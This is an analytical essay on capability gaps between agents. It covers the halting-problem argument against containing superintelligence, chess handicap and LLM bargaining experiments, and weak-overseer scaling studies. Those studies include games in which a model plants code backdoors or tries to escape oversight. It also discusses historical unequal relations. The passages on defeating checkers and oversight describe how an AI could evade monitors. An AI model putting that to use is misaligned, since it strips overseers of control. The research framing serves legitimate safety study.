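People can sometimes predict the result of a process without being able to predict its steps. One reader of *seq rerun belief in intelligence* objects that this is true even of coin tosses, since the total number of heads is predictable and each toss isn't. *Vingean uncertainty* shows how predicting a capable agent is different by comparing Deep Blue with a program called RandomBlue. A novice writes down the probability of each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The novice has the same expectations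 about each program's next move, but should expect to do much better against RandomBlue, because a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the novice missed.

A prediction about the total of a series of coin tosses follows from the odds on each toss. The prediction that Deep Blue will win comes instead from knowing what Deep Blue is trying to do and how good it is at that. The novice's odds on each move can't explain this prediction, because they describe RandomBlue equally well. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on Read the Sequences, compares this to a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport in an unfamiliar city. She can't predict a single turn, but she can predict that they will get there, as long as the friend wants her to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

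A commenter on Arbital's page objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations on paper. That is true in theory, but a person examining one position a second would need more than three years to reproduce one second of play by a program that examines 100 million positions a second. The principle is about predictions that people can make unaided and in time to use them.

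In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gives the proof. If a person could predict all of the system's decisions, she could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the assumption that it is more intelligent. At most, this shows that she can't predict every decision. She may still predict some, just as a beginner can often predict that a chess champion will take an undefended queen. *On Controllability of AI* also accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance.

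The principle doesn't apply to simple games whose best moves everyone knows. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses would be no harder to predict than any careful player. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that a novice who can't predict a chess program's moves still knows that the program won't knock over the board. Nobody could be as sure of the limits on a superintelligence acting in the wider world.

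If people knew what a superintelligence wanted, and knew that nothing could effectively oppose it, they could predict that it would succeed even if they didn't know how. Blocking the methods they had thought of would do little to change that prediction. The same predictability might be good news, since a superintelligence that wanted to help people would probably succeed too.

People can predict much less about a stronger agent if they don't know its goals. *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that they could still draw some conclusions, because efficient ways of collecting and distributing energy are useful for many different goals. But the most valuable evidence would be about the goals. Deep Blue's programmers had this evidence because they had written the rule it used to compare positions. If a system acquires its goals through training, its developers have to infer them from its behaviour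 or internal workings.

A superintelligence that designed a more intelligent successor would face the same difficulty. It would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor would do, and rely on general conclusions that held for all of the successor's possible actions.

### The claim that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle because of a limit on what computers can calculate. A containment strategy, as the paper defines it, stops a program from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act. The argument relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly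 in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite.

The argument for containment being impossible has five steps:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can always tell whether any given program, run on any given input, will harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then runs a routine that harms humans.
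3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if *T* stops. So it harms humans if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
4. Harm can therefore tell whether *T* stops, by checking whether HaltHarm is harmful.
5. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody could compute whether letting it act would be safe.

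The proof is valid, but it rules out only a method that works for every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge makes this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) had already applied the halting problem to machine ethics, and it also notes that an algorithm may solve the problem for some inputs.

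Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification, which proves that software behaves as intended, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty would need to be far more general. CSER answers that engineers have verified an operating system, and that developers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs. It doesn't claim that such an AI would be easy to predict in practice.

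The theorem also isn't specific to gaps in intelligence. The program *T* can be a few lines long, and HaltHarm needs no intelligence. If the theorem showed that humans can't contain a superintelligence, it would also show that they can't contain the software on their phones. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a guarantee that the programs are safe. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca thinks it would also be impossible to fully control AI of human-level intelligence, just as nobody can control a human being in all circumstances.

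A more intelligent checker wouldn't escape this limit either. If a superintelligence were itself a computer program, it could not solve the halting problem for every program, any more than a human could. Even very small programs can be hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues cite simple machines with five states, including about 40 that nobody had been able to prove would or would not stop. In 2024, an online group of researchers and amateurs settled every five-state case, but no general method works for machines of every size.

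The definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires letting every harmless program run. A cautious checker could instead block every program it couldn't prove harmless. It would block some harmless programs but never let a harmful one through, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a checker. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, doesn't include this concession. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, also makes the concession easy to miss.

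A gap in intelligence could still matter, because a superintelligence would be much better than a human at finding harmful programs that a checker would pass by mistake. The theorem leaves this out. A checker may make such mistakes if it always gives a verdict and sometimes lets programs run without proof that they are harmless. The cautious checker, which passes only programs proven harmless, would avoid them, but somebody would first have to define "harm" precisely enough for a proof, and a superintelligence could look for harms that the definition had left out.

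## Experiments and simulations with unequal players

The theorems about games, bargaining and debate mostly assume that players choose the best available strategy. Real players often don't, so this section describes experiments in which people, chess engines and language models face opponents with a large advantage. Most of these experiments measure a narrow kind of gap, and some measure power or information rather than capability.

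### People against extortionate programs

Press and Dyson's theory of extortion left open whether people would refuse unequal terms when refusing costs them money. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this on 60 biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without learning that the opponent was a program or when the game would end. The strong extortioner enforced the three-to-one split of the surplus described earlier, and a mild one enforced three to two. Two generous programs did roughly the opposite, so the person came out ahead if cooperation was incomplete.

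Both extortionate programs earned more than the people they played. The strong extortioner averaged 19.2 euro cents a round, and its opponents about 13. The strongly generous program averaged 23.7 cents, which was less than its opponents' average of about 28 but more than the strong extortioner's. Overall, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners, because people cooperated with them in 68% of rounds and with the extortioners in only 34%. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated.

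Each time a person cut their cooperation with the strong extortioner program by ten percentage points, the person lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9. In theory, someone who always cooperated would have earned about 19 cents a round, and the program about 37.

Hilbe and colleagues think a concern for fairness explains much of this, and more than half of the students said equality had affected their choices. But the extortioners also opened by defecting and never cooperated after both sides had defected, while the generous programs opened by cooperating and sometimes cooperated after mutual defection. People were almost four times as likely to cooperate if the other side had just cooperated. Someone who copied the opponent's last move would therefore have cooperated less with an extortioner, even without caring about fairness.

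The experiment also provides little evidence about intelligence. The programs couldn't plan, so the students were the more capable players. As in Press and Dyson's theory, the programs' advantage came from never changing their strategy.

Later experiments suggest that extortion pays when the extortioner has more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace a partner. The 13 of these players who extorted earned 27.1 cents, while their partners earned 16.1. The 16 who didn't extort earned 22.1 cents, as did their partners. The players chose whether to extort, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

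Without such an advantage, the results are mixed. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people succeeded at extortion only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players beat their partners but earned less than generous players unless they received a €10 bonus. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reported that extortionate players earned more than generous ones, the opposite of what Hilbe and colleagues found.

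### Chess against an engine that starts without a rook

The capability gap is much larger in chess, where the best engines are far stronger than any human. Organisers can measure this gap with a handicap, without changing how the pieces move. They start the engine with a piece missing and look for the human rating at which the two sides score equally.

Chess players use Elo ratings, which convert a difference in rating into an expected score. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

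1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The Elo scale measures how often one side beats the other, so capability itself still has no unit of measurement.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that 19 people played versions of the chess engine Leela in Jerusalem in November 2025. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine played at blitz speed on a home computer. Leela started 31 games without a rook, of which it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The humans' average rating was 2166, so Leela scored about as well in these games as a player rated 2321 would be expected to with all the pieces.

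An extra rook should be enough to win with good play, but the right moves were hard to find, as they are for a novice who moves first in Hex. The chess site Lichess scores moves for accuracy. Nobody won with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

By Leela Chess Zero's estimates, a human needs a rating of about 2400 for a fair match at this speed if the engine gives up a rook, and about 2600 if it gives up a knight. In its evaluation, a rook is worth roughly one pawn more than a knight at the start of the game, so one extra pawn's worth of material makes up for about 200 points in the human's rating, at least in this range.

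The size of a fair handicap depends heavily on time. In blitz games with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, Leela gave up a rook against some of the world's top 50 players and still scored 75%, a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. In another blitz challenge, the engine gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only one player, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14. Many of these opponents probably knew enough to win but didn't have time to work out how.

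Training for the handicap also changes the result. An engine trained to play without a knight beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 losses and 2 draws, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Playing well from a losing position against a fallible human is partly a different skill from playing well against another engine.

The Jerusalem result has some weaknesses. Most of the players who received a rook were between 12 and 23, and young players' ratings often lag behind their strength. More importantly, a handicap protects the weaker player only if the stronger one can't undo it. In Jerusalem the stronger player couldn't, because the organisers removed the rook and the rules of chess fix the legal moves.

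### Bargaining between unequal language models

Chess is zero-sum, so it can't show whether unequal parties manage to cooperate. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied this by having language models bargain over a supply contract. The seller can make a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

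Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in 480 negotiations. Each model was the buyer in half of them, and all 480 ended in a deal. The unequal pairs achieved 96.8% of the possible gains, compared with 96.1% when a model bargained with a copy of itself. This difference could easily be due to chance. The table shows the buyer's share of the gains.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 as buyer | GPT-5-mini as buyer |
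|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 got a larger share of the gains on either side than GPT-5-mini would have got in its place. Both parties' disagreement point was zero, so the stronger model got its larger share by bargaining, whereas the strong farmer's came from a better outside option.

Liang and Xu attribute this mainly to waiting. In the unequal pairs, GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer as seller than GPT-5-mini did, and made an average profit of $931, compared with $680. But when they let GPT-5.2 reason for longer before each offer, negotiations got shorter and the split stayed about the same, which makes it less clear that waiting was the cause.

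The gap in capability also mattered less than patience, which the instructions set by telling each model how much less a deal would be worth to it after each round of delay. Across the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini negotiations, changing these numbers moved the buyer's share between about 26% and 67%, or roughly 40 percentage points. Swapping which model bought and which sold moved it by 17 points.

Capability didn't reliably predict which model would win when the two came from different companies, either. Alibaba's best model in the study, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to Google's or OpenAI's best model. Liang and Xu compare their findings with Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees' AI agents traded real belongings and the more capable agents got better prices. They conclude that this advantage doesn't carry over from one company's models to another's.

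The ability to refuse a losing deal looks more like a threshold. All the models had instructions to refuse any deal that would lose money. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the weakest tier broke this rule in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the top tier never. Nearly all the failures came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. Bargaining theory assumes that a weaker party can recognise an offer worse than no deal, but these models often either couldn't or accepted the offer anyway. Since they faced only their own copies, the result doesn't show how much a stronger model would have taken from them.

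### Models that don't use their advantages

Language models don't always bargain better when they know what the other side wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of a Qwen model negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms to settle, such as price, colour and delivery date. In some trials, one side also received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each arrangement had 100 trials.

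The informed models identified the other side's priorities correctly and early. Yet when only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had it. The seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. Requiring the models to state what they would give and ask for in a trade before each offer didn't make the final deals more efficient.

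The gap here is in information rather than capability, since the same model played both sides. The choice of model may also matter, because Liang and Xu found that Qwen's best model was a weak seller too. But Cosentino and colleagues repeated their experiments with a model from another company, DeepSeek, which makes a quirk of Qwen less likely to explain the whole result.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied bargaining power by having four small OpenAI models each negotiate a house price with a copy of itself. The seller would accept $225,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Human negotiators in an earlier study with the same limits typically settled at $230,000, while the models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500.

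Shah and colleagues then gave one or both sides a better or worse alternative to a deal, and more or less time pressure. These changes had little effect on the models' behavior. When GPT-4o-mini was given full details of the house, its median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, whether the seller was strong or weak.

They conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but four small models are weak evidence for that. Liang and Xu's newer and larger set of models did respond to leverage, though less than theory predicts. Moving from a very patient seller to a very patient buyer should have raised the buyer's share from about 13% to 91%, but it rose from 40% to 71%, about two fifths of the predicted change.

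These models might be poor at using an advantage, or their training might make them too accommodating to try. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The distinction matters for larger capability gaps, because a superintelligence that cared only about its own share would presumably have neither limitation.

### Overseers weaker than the systems they check

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how a weaker model's success at overseeing a stronger one changes with the capability gap between them. Language models played four games in which an overseer played against a system trying to defeat oversight. The researchers gave each model one rating for each role in each game, then compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which model's answers people prefer.

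They assume that skill at a game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, a model can't really play, and small improvements don't help. Above that, its rating in the game rises linearly with its general ability. Once it plays perfectly, further gains in general ability don't raise its rating.

They tested this on a game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the count to 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings levelled off once they had found the best strategy.

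The table gives Engels and colleagues' estimates for the four oversight games at a gap of 400 points in general rating.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which answer is correct | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a planted flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a simulated story | 9.4% |

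These estimates can be applied to nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose ratings in a game rise one for one with general ratings, and the rules give neither side an advantage. An overseer 400 points behind succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points gives a 24% chance of success at each step, but only 6% for both. If the rules give overseers a 400-point head start at every step, a single step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the chance falls to 52%. So intermediate overseers help only if the rules favour overseers enough, and adding too many lowers the overall chance of success because each step can fail.

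The effect of the gap also varies between games. In debate, more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge on the main set of questions, while more capable judges did better. Success therefore depended mostly on the judge's ability rather than on how far the judge was behind the debaters. In the code game, the attacker's rating rose steeply with general ability while the overseer's hardly rose, so a larger gap was much worse for the overseer.

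The success rates are less certain than they look. In the code game, even the strongest attackers beat the weakest overseers only about half the time, so the estimate of 10% seems to depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the models that Engels and colleagues tested. The 51.7% for debate may also overstate the judge's skill, since guessing at random between two answers would be right half the time.

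Other researchers have looked for better ways to use a weak overseer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes work from 2023 on weak-to-strong supervision, which trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one. A strong model trained this way may learn the weak one's mistakes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model only criticises the strong model's answers, and the strong model revises them. This improved the strong model's performance on tests of reasoning and alignment. A weak critic can point out something useful without knowing the full answer, but misleading criticism can do harm.

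*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared debate with letting a single model argue its case to the judge, using code and logic problems. Debate helped in three of five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One independent criticism provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

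The best oversight procedure may also depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two models work through their disagreements step by step. The collaborative method scored 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones. If this holds up, a larger gap calls for a different oversight rule, not just more oversight. So far, the result rests on one pair of debating models and three levels of judge.

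Human judges may not behave like weak AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) kept the debater the same, varied the judge, and measured what each judge knew beforehand. Its title gives the main result. Experiments with AI judges may therefore understate how well debate would work for people, although human judges would face debaters much further ahead of them than the ones in these studies.

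### A simulated thousandfold gap

A simulation can make the capability gap between agents arbitrarily large, which experiments with existing models can't do. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses, most of which are useless. An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the most useful hypothesis available instead of picking one at random.

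Luuk compares a "superintelligent" agent with β = 0.9 to a nearly random one with β = 0.0009, a ratio of 1,000. Some scenarios add chokepoints, important steps that need authorisation and take much longer than an ordinary test. The table shows the average time each agent took to make all the discoveries it could. An ordinary test takes 1 unit of time in the digital tasks and 100 in the physical ones.

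| Task | Nearly random agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 814 | 10.5 | 77-fold |
| Digital with chokepoints | 927 | 51.5 | 18-fold |
| Physical | 80,626 | 979 | 82-fold |
| Physical with chokepoints | 79,062 | 1,846 | 43-fold |

A thousandfold difference in β gives a much smaller advantage because the weaker agent sometimes gets lucky. If a share *r* of the available hypotheses is useful, an agent picks a useful one with probability

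β + (1 − β)*r*.

When one hypothesis in 100 is useful, this figure is 90.1% for the stronger agent and 1.09% for the weaker one, a ratio of about 83. In an easier task where most of the knowledge already existed and nobody had added useless hypotheses, the stronger agent was only 1.9 times faster.

Luuk argues that chokepoints slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, which is true relative to the agents' own speed. In the digital task, chokepoints made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the weaker agent only 1.1 times as long. But they added 41 units to the superintelligent agent's time, compared with 113 to the weaker agent's. The same delay increases a short time by a larger proportion than a long one, even if both agents are equally good at getting through it. With the chokepoints in place, the superintelligent agent still finished nearly 16 times faster than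 the weaker agent did without them.

The model also assumes much of what it would need to show. Its agents can't bypass a chokepoint, persuade somebody to approve a request sooner, or invent a faster test. β can't exceed 1, and an agent at that maximum was at most 12% faster than the one at 0.9, so the simulation leaves almost no room for a more intelligent agent to be faster. Each agent works alone, so the simulation contains no bargaining, deception or conflict.

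Luuk acknowledges that the simulation isn't an empirical model of real AI systems and that its strongest assumption is that each test takes a fixed time. If better instruments made later tests faster, a more intelligent agent could gain a larger advantage than the simulation allows. The results are still useful for the more modest claim that intelligence can't remove a delay that really is unavoidable.

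### Slopes, thresholds and the distance to superintelligence

None of these experiments shows strategic principles changing once the capability gap reaches a certain size. In chess, a weaker human can compete when the stronger side gives up more material. In bargaining, the stronger model gets more of the gains, but agreement is no less common. Both effects seem gradual, although Liang and Xu's pairing of two models can't show how the effect varies with the size of the gap.

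The smooth decline in oversight is partly an assumption. Engels and colleagues chose a formula in which success falls steadily towards zero as the gap in game ratings grows, and they modelled skill with straight lines that have flat ends. Fitting those shapes to a limited range of models wouldn't reveal a sudden break beyond that range. Their model does include one threshold, the minimum ability a player needs to play at all. An overseer below that minimum isn't really overseeing. The models that accepted loss-making contracts may have been below a similar minimum. In both cases, the threshold depends on the weaker party's own ability, not on the size of the gap.

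The gaps are also small compared with the one that matters for superintelligence. A 400-point lead means winning about ten times as often as losing. The players who received a rook at a local event in Jerusalem had ratings from 1900 to 2463, a spread of more than 400 points, though on a different scale. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini were two tiers of one company's products. Only the chess experiments include a party that is clearly beyond every human, and it is superior only at chess.

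*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that the gap between humans and a superhuman AI could lead to qualitatively different failures from those in its experiments, where the judge and the model being judged had similar designs and training data. This is difficult to test because researchers need to know the right answers to calculate an overseer's success rate, so they use problems that people can already solve or check. These methods can't measure a weak overseer's success on problems that no human could check, which is what researchers would want to know.

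## Existing relations between parties of very unequal ability

Experiments with unequal players rarely last more than a few hours, but animals, peoples, states and professions have lived with large inequalities for much longer. The evidence from these relations is observational, and the parties often differ in power, information and intelligence at once, so it is hard to be sure which difference produced a given result.

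### Honeyguides and honey hunters

The greater honeyguide, an African bird, eats beeswax. It can find wild bees' nests but can't cope with the bees. People can subdue the bees with smoke and open the nest with an axe. The bird leads people to a nest by calling to them and flying from tree to tree, and then the people take the honey and the bird eats the wax. The University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) stresses that nobody trains or coerces the birds. The people are far more intelligent, but the bird has better information about nests.

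People can also ask honeyguides for help. Yao honey hunters in Mozambique make a loud trill followed by a grunt. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, played recordings of this call and of other human and animal sounds. The call raised the chance that a honeyguide would guide the researchers from about 33% to 66%, and the chance of finding a nest this way from 17% to 54%. The signal is a local convention. Hadza hunters in Tanzania whistle instead. BirdGuides' *Honeyguides lead people to honey, study finds* reports that honeyguides there were over three times more likely to cooperate when they heard the Hadza whistle than when they heard the Yao call.

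These results support Grace's view that humans don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. They also show that an exchange needs little communication, since the bird doesn't have to understand why people want honey and nobody has to explain the terms to it.

How people treat the honeyguides that lead them to bees' nests varies from place to place. Yao hunters leave wax for the bird. *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza-honeyguide interactions* (Wood, Pontzer and colleagues, 2014) reports that honeyguides raised the rate at which Hadza men found nests by 560%, and that the Hadza got an estimated 8–10% of their diet with the birds' help. Yet the men hid, buried and burned honeycomb to keep the bird hungry, so that it would guide them again.

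A honeyguide that gets no reward seems to have no way to retaliate. Some honey-hunting peoples believe that it will lead anyone who fails to reward it to a lion or a venomous snake. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode, 2025) reports on 108 hunts recorded in Mozambique in 2018. In four of them, the bird led people to a snake or a dead mammal. This was no more common after unrewarded hunts, and the birds had probably misremembered where the nests were. Four cases are too few to rule out punishment. But the belief in punishment is part of the reason Yao hunters reward honeyguides, so it may protect the birds even if it is false. A stronger party that understood honeyguides better might stop rewarding them.

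The exchange is also vulnerable to substitutes. VOA reports that honey hunting is declining because shop-bought honey and sugar are easy to get. Fewer people need the birds' help, even though the birds are as good at finding nests as ever.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites off larger "client" fish, but it prefers to eat the mucus that protects the client's skin, which harms the client. The client can't cheat in return. It can only stay, swim off or chase the cleaner away. The gap between them is in their options, and isn't clearly one of intelligence, since both are fish.

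Cleaner fish seem to refrain from cheating because their clients can react. *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (Triki, Li Richter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which cleaners scraped indiscriminately at clients that researchers had anaesthetised. The anaesthetic removed the clients' ability to leave or fight back without making the cleaners more capable or changing what they liked to eat.

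Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, modelled how much cheating a client will put up with. Let *k* be the client's initial need for cleaning and *t* the time since the visit began. The benefit of staying a moment longer is *k* − *t*, because fewer parasites are left as time passes. If *x* is the harm from cheating at that moment, the client stays as long as

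*k* − *t* > *x*.

A client with a need of 0.8 will tolerate harm of up to 0.6 at time 0.2, but only up to 0.2 at time 0.6. The cleaner doesn't know *k*, so it does best to cheat less as the visit goes on. Pessina and colleagues found this pattern on the reef and in the laboratory, in two species of cleaner. People in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, by contrast, tend to cooperate less as the end approaches.

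The model assumes that the two fish never meet again. So the freedom to leave can restrain the party that is able to cheat, even without the threat of future punishment that supports cooperation in most repeated games. But this freedom gives less protection to clients with many parasites, because they need cleaning badly and will put up with more cheating before they leave.

Cleaners generally cooperate more when other clients are watching (Binning, Rey and colleagues, 2017, *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*). Some cleaners exploit onlookers by stroking a small client to attract a bystander, which they can then bite. Triki and colleagues note that cleaners also tend to treat predators better than harmless clients.

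### Livestock

Humans are far more intelligent than both chickens and honeyguides, yet they set all the terms for chickens and, in a sense, bargain with honeyguides. *Defining a Farmed Animal* (Javanaud and Poore, 2026) defines life under human control as one in which humans largely determine where an animal can go, which natural behaviours it can express and how well it fares. A farmer doesn't need a chicken's willing cooperation, and the chicken can't leave, whereas a honey hunter can't make a wild honeyguide search for bees' nests.

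Control on this scale can also leave the weaker party unable to live without the stronger one. *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports that breeders have increased the weight of meat chickens up to fivefold since the middle of the twentieth century. Farmers kill these birds at five to seven weeks old. In one study, letting them live to nine weeks instead of five raised their death rate sevenfold, because their hearts and lungs don't keep up with their muscles. Most would die if people released them, so their disagreement point has become death, whereas a wild jungle fowl's is ordinary life in a forest.

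Some scholars describe domestication as a mutual relationship. *Farm Animals Are Long Away from Natural Behavior* adopts a definition by the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, in which the domesticated species gains an advantage over its wild relatives. Chickens have gained in numbers, with about 22.7 billion alive at any one time. But a species can multiply while its members live short, painful lives, so population size is a poor measure of how well the weaker party is doing.

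Livestock have some legal protection. European Union law imposes a general duty to prevent "unnecessary pain, suffering, or injury" to farmed animals, but excludes invertebrates. The main federal animal welfare law in the United States largely excludes farmed animals. This arrangement resembles Hume's account of creatures too weak to resist, and the stronger party decides what counts as gentle treatment and which animals to include.

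### The fur trade and treaties with Native Americans

Relations between colonial powers and indigenous peoples involved large gaps in power, and each side had information the other lacked. There is no good evidence that the two sides differed in intelligence, although Hume's contemporaries often claimed they did.

In the fur trade around Hudson Bay, the English had metal goods and guns, while Cree and other indigenous hunters knew the land and caught the animals. The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, kept small groups of men at scattered posts and depended on these hunters for furs and much of its food. The hunters were demanding customers. In one speech that the company's traders wrote down, an indigenous leader asked for light guns with locks that wouldn't freeze in winter. The economic historians Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis found that the company paid more for furs at posts where French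 traders competed for them, much as clients of cleaner fish get better terms when they can go elsewhere. In 1821 the company merged with its main remaining rival, the North West Company, and many hunters could no longer sell to anyone else.

Treaties followed a similar course. Commonplace's *Indian Treaties Redux* notes that the Iroquois still had great power in negotiations in colonial times. A University of Nebraska–Lincoln history of the Great Plains explains that the colonising powers made treaties because they couldn't defeat the Native Americans by force. After 1812 the balance of population shifted, and treaties became a way to acquire land from peoples who were often too poor and hard pressed to refuse. In many cases, US negotiators got consent only through fraud and duress.

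The early United States also broke treaties that its leaders wanted to keep. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how George Washington, fearing a war, ordered General Josiah Harmar to remove settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to the tribes. Harmar evicted some, but more kept coming. By 1786 the Cherokee, Shawnee, Delaware and other peoples had formed an alliance in response. The United States was made up of millions of people, many of whom gained from breaking promises that others had made, whereas bargaining theory usually treats the stronger party as a single agent that either keeps its word or doesn't.

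The formal principle hardly changed as the balance of power shifted. In the 1820s, US Attorney General William Wirt still described a Native American nation as free and independent, and wrote that such nations "treat, or refuse to treat, at their pleasure". But the terms of their treaties were already changing. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, attributes the terms to the difference in power that opened up in the 1820s. In his study, *U.S. treaty making with American Indians*, he measured the harshness of almost 600 documents from their wording. He found that terms worsened as the United States grew stronger, and that a later change in who could negotiate on its behalf made little difference.

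Some treaties gave the stronger party the power to change the terms. In 1861, the Arapaho and Cheyenne of the Upper Arkansas agreed that the President, with the assent of Congress, could change any provision of their earlier treaties. Congress ended treaty-making with tribes in 1871. According to American Indian Magazine's *1871*, Congress agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties already in force but would no longer recognise any tribe as an independent nation.

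An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills for the Lakota and required the consent of three quarters of their adult men before any of the land could change hands. After prospectors found gold there, the United States took the hills in 1877 with the signatures of only about a tenth of the men. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Lakota have refused because they want the land back. By then, ruling for the Lakota no longer threatened the United States' control of the land.

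### What triggers extra duties in law

American courts developed special rules for these unequal treaties. One is that judges should read a treaty as its Native American signatories would have understood it. This rule addresses a gap in information, since US officials usually drafted the treaties in English. The courts also compared the tribes to wards under a guardian, which treats a lack of power as a lack of competence. Guardianship was supposed to protect the tribes, but in 1903 the Supreme Court relied partly on this comparison when it allowed Congress to break a treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche.

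Private law imposes extra duties on abler parties too, but few of these duties depend directly on how much abler a party is.

| Legal rule | What triggers it | Whether it compares the parties' abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | One party takes on power over another's affairs | No |
| Guardianship | A person can't make a particular decision | No |
| Unconscionable dealing | One party knowingly exploits another's serious disadvantage | In part |
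| Consumer protection | A business deals with a private individual | No |

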